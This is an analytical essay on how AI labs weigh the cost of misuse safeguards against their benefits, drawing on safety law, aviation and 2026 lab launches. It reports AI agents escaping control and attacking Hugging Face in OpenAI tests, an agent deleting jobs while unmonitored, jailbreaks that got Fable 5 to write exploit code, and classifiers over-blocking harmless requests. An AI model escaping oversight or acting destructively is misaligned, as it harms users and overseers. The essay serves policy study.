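Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer who is prosecuted must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Regulators describe the goal as making risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

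The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of a tunnel collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said the employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The employer can forgo a safety measure only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure is still compulsory if the sacrifice slightly outweighs the expected benefit.

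No law defines "gross". The workplace safety regulator, HSE, says it has no formula, but its guidance cites factors presented at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry heard that costs could be up to about 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, about 2 times for low risks to the public, and about 10 times for high risks to the public. The table applies these factors to HSE's £2,264,000 cost of a fatal injury, at $1.30 to the pound.

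| Factor | Spending required per expected death averted | Expected deaths the $160 million cascade must prevent each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit test) | $2.9 million | 54 |
| 2 | $5.9 million | 27 |
| 3 | $8.8 million | 18 |
| 10 | $29 million | 5.4 |

At the US health department's central value of $14.1 million per death prevented, with no multiplier, the cascade would have to prevent about 11 deaths a year to justify its cost. British law therefore demands more spending than American practice only for high risks. A lab that multiplied the American value by the British factor of 10 would spend $141 million per expected death averted, which neither country's regulators normally require.

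Even a large multiplier justifies only modest spending when an accident is unlikely enough. HSE's guidance gives the example of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, and that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Using older, lower values for preventing deaths and injuries, HSE calculates that eliminating the risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300. With a multiplier of 10, the company might have to spend up to £93,000.

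HSE has two other ways to deal with such cases. It expects companies to follow established good practice first, and they cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to justify doing less. It also treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggests limiting the risk of death for a member of the public to 1 in 10,000 a year, and regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. For an accident at a single site that could kill 50 people or more, the suggested limit is 1 in 5,000 a year.

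The separate limit for large accidents matters because a lab that looked only at individual risk could overlook a catastrophe. Suppose a model created a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people somewhere in the world. Each person's own yearly risk would be only about 1 in 80 million, far below HSE's line for broadly acceptable risks, but the chance of the attack would be 50 times the limit for a large accident. HSE meant that limit for industrial sites, so it doesn't transfer directly to AI.

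### Severity classes in aircraft certification

Aircraft regulators leave cost out of the calculation. A manufacturer has to list the ways each system could fail, classify the effects by severity, and show that each failure is rare enough for its class. US and European guidance use the same scale.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
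| Major | Much reduced safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The figure of 1 in a billion comes from accident records. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them.

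Manufacturers can show by calculation that they meet such a demanding limit because they combine parts whose failure rates they know. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation holds only if the failures really are independent, and the limit it must meet depends on the severity class assigned to the failure. When Boeing analysed the flight-control system later involved in two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, it assumed that pilots would react quickly to a malfunction, so it rated one as less than catastrophic. That rating allowed the system to rely on a single sensor.

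Aviation regulators require more careful development for software whose failure would be more serious. The industry standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. Regulators don't estimate the probability that software will fail, because a programming error is present from the start and appears whenever the right conditions arise.

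### Negligence and the Hand formula

Courts usually judge safety after somebody has suffered harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard depended on three quantities. The owner is negligent if:

B < P × L

In Hand's formula, B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability of harm, P should be the size of that reduction, and the formula then makes the same comparison as a break-even test. Hand put no numbers into the formula, and juries rarely do. They generally decide whether the defendant took reasonable care.

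The injured person normally has to prove both that the defendant was negligent and that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. The second requirement could defeat many claims over AI safeguards. If a classifier would have stopped one attack in five, leaving it out might be clearly negligent under Hand's formula. But a victim could show only a 20% chance that the classifier would have stopped the attack, which is well short of "probably". A lab that considered only its legal liability could therefore leave out a safeguard that was well worth its cost.

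### The Ford Pinto memo

A company that writes down its calculation takes a different legal risk. The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had a fuel tank that could rupture in a rear-end collision. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published a Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives saved.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
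| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote this memo for the federal road safety agency, to argue against a proposed standard for fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The figures covered cars and light trucks from all American manufacturers, and the $200,000 per death came from the agency. Many people still wrongly believe that Ford used the memo to decide that paying Pinto victims would be less expensive than fixing the car. The judge in the best-known Pinto trial did not let the jury see the memo.

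Ford still lost that trial, and the evidence against it was strong. The appeals court in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) noted that improvements costing $15.30 per car would have protected the fuel tank in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

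The memo's conclusion also depended on a value of life that now looks far too low. At $13 million per life, the 180 deaths alone would count as $2.3 billion, while the change would cost roughly $1 billion in today's money, so the same method would have supported the standard.

Using a better value might not have helped Ford with a jury. W. Kip Viscusi gave hypothetical cases to nearly 500 jury-eligible people, and reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) that they tended to punish companies that had analysed the risks and costs. Companies that had used a higher value of life faced larger awards, probably because jurors took that value as a starting point. This gives a lab's lawyers a reason to discourage written calculations, though the lab would probably choose worse safeguards without them.

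### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is an early test of how courts will treat a lab accused of inadequate safeguards. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, not of negligence. The state therefore doesn't have to follow Hand's formula, though parts of its argument resemble a negligence claim.

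California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

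If other labs have the same problem, that supports OpenAI's claim that it is hard to solve. It is a weaker defence against the charge of poor monitoring, because a lab that knows its agents may escape has more reason to watch them. None of the state's allegations has yet gone to trial.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, too little to influence decisions about safeguards. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million people who had seen misleading statements, each would owe $2.5 billion. The court order could matter more than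 either penalty, since it could set requirements that OpenAI would have to meet whatever they cost.

The suit concerns models being tested, from which OpenAI had deliberately removed some protections, so a ruling might have little bearing on classifiers used on customers' traffic. But the suit's focus on what OpenAI told the public could affect every lab, because a lab that advertises a safeguard may be liable for deception if it turned the safeguard off without saying so.

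### What transfers to AI

Each of these procedures depends on information or conditions that AI labs partly lack.

| Procedure | Who has to prove what | When cost can limit protection | What AI labs lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4 | The agency, that benefits justify costs | Always | A reliable forecast of harm without the safeguard |
| Security break-even | The agency, that the required reduction is plausible | Always | Evidence that a safeguard achieves the reduction |
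| US nuclear rules | The operator, that protection is adequate; the regulator, that upgrades are worthwhile | Only above the minimum | Well-tested models of how accidents happen |
| ALARP | The company, that doing more would cost grossly too much | Only when the cost is grossly disproportionate | Long-established good practice |
| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer, that failures are rare enough | Never, within the safety assessment | Known failure rates and independent failures |
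| Negligence | The injured person, that a reasonable precaution was missing and would probably have worked | When the burden exceeds the expected loss | Clear causes after an attack |

Of these regulatory approaches, aviation's numerical limits are the least suited to AI labs. The example lab handles 200 billion exchanges a year, so a limit of one catastrophe per billion exchanges would allow 200 a year. To keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1%, the lab would need a limit of about one per 20 trillion exchanges. No test could confirm that it met this limit, and labs have no failure records like those for a pump from which to calculate the rate. AI transparency laws mainly require labs to disclose how they manage risk, and don't set such limits.

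A lab can't multiply the miss rates of a model and its classifier as an engineer does for two pumps, because attackers search for jailbreaks that get past both, and one disguise may be enough. The ban on catastrophic single failures is still useful, because a lab can check whether one bug or mistaken setting would switch off all its protection. Anthropic's contractor traffic had that kind of weakness. Aviation's treatment of software is also a better guide than its failure rates, since it requires more care as the possible harm grows without relying on an estimate of the probability.

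The British burden of proof suits AI because a lab knows far more than outsiders do about its models, its traffic and the cost of its safeguards, so it is best placed to explain why it did not do more. Because the test compares cost with risk, it also becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper. In early 2025, a lab could plausibly have argued that classifiers adding 23.7% to its computing costs were disproportionate to the risk. That argument became much harder to make once Anthropic had cut the overhead to about 1%. Good practice is a less reliable guide, because a method can become standard before anyone knows whether it will work on the next generation of models.

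The nuclear minimum is attractive for the gravest harms, because their probability estimates are too weak to be the only basis for a decision. But someone has to define the minimum, and a lab that defines its own can lower it when a competitor releases a stronger model. The NRC's second tier fits labs less well. It protects operators from repeated, expensive changes to plants built to run for decades. A lab has a much weaker claim to that protection because it replaces its models every few months and can often update a classifier without touching the model.

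## How labs decide now, from their frameworks and disclosures

Except in emergencies, no regulator tells frontier labs which classifiers to run or how many harmless requests they may block. The largest labs have written their own frameworks for severe risks, each with a test that safeguards must pass before a dangerous model goes on general release. The tests contain no numbers and barely mention the downsides of safeguards. Labs still trade safety against usefulness whenever they set a classifier's threshold, and their announcements since June 2026 reveal much about how.

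### The tests in the frameworks

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm when a model reaches the High or Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. A model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, for example, has reached one of these levels. For GPT-5.6, staff described the safeguards in an internal report, which a Safety Advisory Group used to make a recommendation. OpenAI says it then decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

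Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is built around a "strong argument" standard. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It does promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. This promise is more concrete but hard to verify, because Anthropic's red-teaming results don't rule out that the later design is somewhat easier to break.

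Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of these levels can go on general release only after a governance body accepts a safety case showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

None of the three companies puts a number on "sufficiently", "strong" or "acceptable". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the UK's AI Security Institute expected more testing to find further universal jailbreaks. This suggests that OpenAI thinks a lab can sufficiently minimize a risk even if skilled testers with inside information will probably break the safeguards again.

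At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. The Trust is an oversight body with no financial stake in the company. So at both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who normally decide whether safeguards are good enough are also responsible for the company's revenue.

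### Where cost and competitors come in

OpenAI's test doesn't mention cost, but the company weighs benefits earlier, when it decides what its safeguards should block. It lets ordinary users get help with debugging, security education and finding flaws in code under a person's direction, because it believes broad access to these abilities currently helps defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The August 2026 report concluded that they pass a "societal cost-benefit test", as the financial site Webull reported. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about this. Another weakness of the test is that if Claude as a whole does far more good than harm, it will pass even if Anthropic leaves out an inexpensive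 safeguard. US agencies guard against this by testing each increase in a rule's strictness separately.

The cost of an individual safeguard comes up only in an appendix to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's measure if that measure reduces risk significantly more than its own and Anthropic could match it at the same cost or less. It doesn't promise to delay a release in the meantime.

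Anthropic's policy now depends more on what competitors do. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise because the least careful developers would set the pace if only careful ones paused. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. It may still delay a model in other cases.

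The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

These exceptions have some justification, since a safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can easily switch models. But each lab can cite the others as a reason to use its exception, and Anthropic and OpenAI judge for themselves when theirs apply. Requiring the board's approval or a public announcement makes an exception more embarrassing to use, which is probably the main protection against abuse.

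Labs can also change their frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July, changing its threshold for novel biological weapons once and its threshold for automated AI research twice. thezvi expects labs to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should honor it anyway, because that is the point of committing in advance. Some revisions are inevitable when the science is this young, but they are harder to trust when they come just before a release.

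### What the law requires labs to disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any involvement by outside evaluators. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about these risks can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

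Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says that the company has a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The policy concentrates on extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and does not use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions it would stop being acceptable. This is closer to an account of the decision than anything SB 53 requires, but companies publish only a summary, and only where doing so would help people assess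 or reduce the risk.

Neither the law nor the code requires a lab to publish a safeguard's drawbacks or the alternatives it rejected. SB 53 may also encourage labs to word their commitments vaguely, because it is much easier to show that a lab broke a promise to keep its false-positive rate below 0.1% and its recall above 95% than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

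On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers) to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

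In cybersecurity, Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It accepted that the larger margin would block more harmless requests because it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem.

Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's assessments showed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

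Anthropic's choice of the broad classifier over a delay reveals little about how it weighs a missed attack against a false alarm, because the classifier was better for nearly all users. A biologist would have to use an older model in either case, but a programmer did not have to wait weeks for Fable 5. The classifier did have two drawbacks compared with a delay. The outside test described earlier found that a blocked request could produce an error instead of a fallback, and an attacker might find a way around the classifier, which would be impossible if the model were still unreleased. Anthropic's decision not to launch with a narrower classifier is better evidence of how it makes that tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms.

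After protests over its hidden safeguard on AI development requests, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback and told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Tech Defused's *Anthropic built export controls into the model itself* reports that academics and industry observers saw both a safety and a commercial motive in the restrictions on distillation, which also make it harder for competitors to catch up. If a safeguard protects a lab's market position, the lab has a reason to run it even when it prevents little harm, so outsiders should be more sceptical of the stated benefit.

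### The Amazon report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that the order barred customers outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

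Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had got past the safety margin but had not reached the abilities the classifiers are mainly meant to protect.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic, which showed her the report, had a strong interest in this conclusion. Still, the claim about weaker models is easy to check for anyone with the report and access to those models. If it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they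 could not already get elsewhere.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

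By Anthropic's account, the new classifier prevented almost no additional harm from that technique, since attackers could use Haiku 4.5 instead. It may still have been worth deploying. The suspension had left every user without the model for 19 days, which is worse than any false-positive rate, and more false alarms in coding were a small drawback by comparison. But that benefit came from satisfying a government, and a lab that recorded it as harm prevented would overestimate how much harm the classifier prevents. Programmers also still get the extra false alarms, even though the suspension is over.

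### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute showed that labs and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, with five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

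- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no fix will be available soon, but they cannot lower it.

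Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the Amazon technique would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right.

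Measuring a jailbreak against the other tools an attacker could use is sensible, since a lab should measure the harm a safeguard prevents in the same way. But the scores can go out of date quickly. A jailbreak that is harmless because other models can do the same thing could become serious if those models' developers strengthened their safeguards.

The scale also doesn't account for the downsides of a fix. Suppose two jailbreaks both score CJS-2, but blocking the first would flag 1,000 harmless requests a day and blocking the second would flag a million. The scale gives them the same priority, though a lab should be much quicker to block the first.

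Anthropic's policy on what the classifiers should block has a similar gap. It sorts requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find counts as low-risk, and Anthropic says letting Fable 5 find and fix them is beneficial. But Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of the safety margin. It doesn't publish how large that fraction is or how many more high-risk requests it catches by blocking them.

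### The August change in biology

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks to a weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85%. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Professional biologists gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

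Nearly two months after launch, the model had been available for a total of about 40 days. That fits Anthropic's estimate that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

It is harder to tell whether the change weakened the safeguard, because Anthropic did not publish recall before and after. It did check that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. If recall stayed the same, 85% of the fallbacks had added no protection, and the only reason to accept them was that no better classifier existed yet. If recall fell a little, then Anthropic decided in August that the extra protection was no longer worth the inconvenience. Anthropic says it later released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

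Evidence from real misuse is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers notable cases between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. But Fable 5 was available for only the last part of that period, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had noticed.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra

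In July, OpenAI made a similar choice in cybersecurity with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company described this as starting conservatively and improving with experience. If a safeguard blocks a request in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user can easily retry it on a less capable model.

"Potentially harmful" covers both real attacks and ordinary security work, and OpenAI hasn't said how many of the additional blocks were of each kind. The tenfold increase in blocks therefore doesn't show that ten times as much harm was prevented.

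OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens to hundreds of steps. If each step had an independent 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker would complete 100 steps without a block only about once in 38,000 tries. The argument is weaker if attackers can retry blocked steps, because they would then need only about 111 attempts. But about 11 of those would be blocked, giving the lab a good chance to notice the account. OpenAI's tolerance for narrow jailbreaks therefore makes sense only if it acts on repeated flags. It has a system that can do so by restricting or banning accounts.

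In biology, GPT-5.6 became more permissive. OpenAI tested the models' own refusals, without classifiers, on deliberately difficult prompts.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology requests refused | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Unsafe answers to the most severe requests | 4.2% | 5.7% |

OpenAI calls the increase in unsafe answers a slight regression. It could partly be noise, and the classifiers should catch most of the extra unsafe answers. Relaxing the model's refusals while keeping the classifiers strict is reasonable if the classifiers can tell harmless biology from harmful biology better than the model can.

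OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity, for several weeks to strengthen protections against misuse and unauthorized actions. It expected the stricter safeguards to cause friction for legitimate users, including in long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. It first let a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, and planned wider access for defenders later.

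OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and lets verified security professionals apply for more permissive access. If the higher-risk accounts are 100 times as likely as average to send a harmful request, a strict classifier applied only to them blocks roughly a hundredth as many harmless requests for each harmful one it catches as it would across all accounts. However, an honest user whom OpenAI wrongly places in that group is blocked repeatedly instead of once.

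### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic made a different trade-off in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent normally asks the user before it runs commands that could do damage, but in auto mode a classifier checks its actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic accepted a version that, in its tests, wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

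A 17% miss rate would be alarming in a safeguard against biological weapons, but it is easier to defend in auto mode because the typical harm is smaller and people often skip the permission checks altogether. thezvi recounts an incident from the August Risk Report in which an Anthropic employee ran agents without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. A check that catches 83% of dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise switch permission checks off. For someone who carefully reads every approval request, auto mode may be less safe.

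### What the choices imply about the price of a miss

No lab has published how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, but its choices put limits on the number. The estimates below are inferences and depend on invented rates of harmful requests. A stricter setting is worth choosing if:

(extra harmful requests caught) × (harm from one miss) > (extra harmless requests blocked) × (loss from one false alarm)

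If one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous, then out of a million actions, Anthropic's auto mode catches 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly blocks about 4,000 harmless ones. That is better than no check if preventing one dangerous action is worth at least 48 false alarms. Anthropic could instead have required approval for every action. If users judged every request correctly, this would have caught the other 17 but added about 996,000 interruptions, or roughly 59,000 for each additional dangerous action caught. By offering auto mode, Anthropic implies that preventing one dangerous action is worth fewer than 59,000 interruptions.

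Suppose one in 1,000 biology requests is harmful. Fable 5's launch classifier blocked perhaps 850,000 more harmless requests per million than the August classifier did. If it also caught 5 percentage points more of the harmful ones, it blocked 50 more harmful requests per million, or one for every 17,000 additional harmless requests blocked.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the change in the model's refusals would produce about 15 more unsafe answers and about 72,000 fewer needless refusals per million biology requests. The change is worthwhile if one unsafe answer does less harm than about 4,800 needless refusals. If OpenAI's classifiers catch 94.8% of the unsafe answers, as they did in its difficult biology test, fewer than one of the 15 would get through, and the threshold would rise to about 92,000 needless refusals.

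| Choice | What it implies about one miss |
|---|---|
| Auto mode instead of no check | Worth more than 48 false alarms |
| Auto mode instead of approving every action | Worth less than about 59,000 |
| Fable 5's launch classifier instead of the August one | Worth more than about 17,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's biology refusals instead of GPT-5.5's, without classifiers | Worth less than about 4,800 |
| The same, with classifiers | Worth less than about 92,000 |

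If the comparison left out the classifiers, OpenAI would seem to care much less than Anthropic about biological misuse. Once they are included, the two labs' choices are consistent with both accepting the same number of false alarms, anywhere from 17,000 to 92,000. Inferring a lab's priorities from one layer of its safeguards is therefore a mistake. OpenAI's change may also have been unintentional, since training can alter refusals by accident. Anthropic did not have the August classifier available in June.

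Anthropic's implied minimum is modest in dollar terms. If each fallback costs users 10 cents, the 17,000 false alarms per additional catch cost them $1,700. At $13 million per life, that is worth paying if at least one in about 7,600 additional catches prevents a death. If each fallback instead costs a researcher $10, at least one in 76 must prevent a death, which is much harder to believe for a chatbot that mostly gets questions about lab results and homework.

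A false alarm does less harm to the user if the flagged request can be retried on a weaker model instead of being refused. If this fallback is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, a lab can accept ten times as many false alarms to catch the same amount of misuse. This probably partly explains why Anthropic and OpenAI both widened their safeguards when they offered this kind of fallback.

### What labs leave out

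Labs publish a lot about what their models can do and how testers attacked them, and they also disclose some embarrassing failures. Anthropic's August Risk Report revealed that its biology classifiers had been off for contractors for eleven months, which The Next Web considered the report's most serious disclosure. thezvi was glad that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed so much.

Labs publish much less about how much harm a safeguard prevents, though the August report does include some estimates of risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop a novel biological weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall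 range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce. thezvi thinks several of the estimates are much too low.

The range still helps in judging whether an intervention is worth its cost. Valuing the deaths at $17 trillion, the earlier figure for US deaths from Covid-19, gives an expected loss of $34 billion a year at the top of the range and $85 million at the bottom. The example lab's $160 million probe cascade would pay for itself at the top if it removed half a percent of the risk, but at the bottom it would not pay for itself even if it removed all of the risk. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. At ten times the damage, the cascade would need to remove 0.05% of the risk at the top and 19% at the bottom to pay for itself.

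But these probabilities describe the danger from such weapons in general. To decide whether to deploy a classifier, a lab needs to know how much its own model adds to that danger and how much the classifier would reduce it.

Figures on the drawbacks of interventions are just as incomplete. Labs sometimes give the extra compute as a percentage, but not in dollars, and they don't estimate what blocked users lose. Without a starting rate, an 85% fall in biology fallbacks could leave a user meeting one or two a day, or almost none. Anthropic said the classifier it built after the Amazon report flags more harmless coding requests, but not how many. OpenAI gave recall for GPT-5.6's classifiers but no false-positive rate.

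Labs almost never disclose the options they rejected. Anthropic's explanation that it could have delayed Fable 5 is an exception, and it makes the decision much easier to judge. The decision would be easier still to judge if Anthropic had shown how many harmful and harmless requests a few other thresholds would have blocked.

Labs have a good reason to keep some details secret, since precise information about a classifier's weak points would help attackers. That reason doesn't cover the number of biologists they block or the money they spend on computing, which they more likely leave out because of commercial secrecy and fear of how a jury would react to a written calculation. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, while outsiders see only the public version. Anthropic must send a report for external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if the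 report covers a model capable of automating AI research and its public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The trust did not ask for a review of the August report.

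## Proposed criteria for deciding which safeguards to deploy

Value-of-life calculations, regulators' procedures and the labs' own frameworks each answer part of the question of which safeguards to run.

| Approach | Question it answers | What the lab has to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life (VSL), with break-even analysis | Does the safeguard prevent enough expected deaths to be worth its cost? | The cost, the likely death toll, and whether the cut in risk is above the break-even point | The result can depend on a guess about a very rare disaster, and the people at risk never agreed to it |
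| Regulatory practice | Does the company meet a minimum, and has it taken every further precaution whose cost is in proportion? | How accidents happen and what counts as good practice | Labs lack failure records, and somebody has to define the minimum |
| Lab frameworks | Could the model do severe harm, and do its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk? | The model's abilities, the likely attackers and the red-team results | There are no numbers and little comparison of costs, and the lab judges itself |

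The frameworks are good at identifying which models are dangerous, regulators have long experience with minimum standards, and VSL works best for comparing one safeguard with another. A lab could use each for the part it does well, in five steps:

1. If a model gives people real help towards a catastrophe, set a limit on the remaining risk that cost cannot override. Choose the least costly set of safeguards that meets the limit, or restrict or withhold the model.
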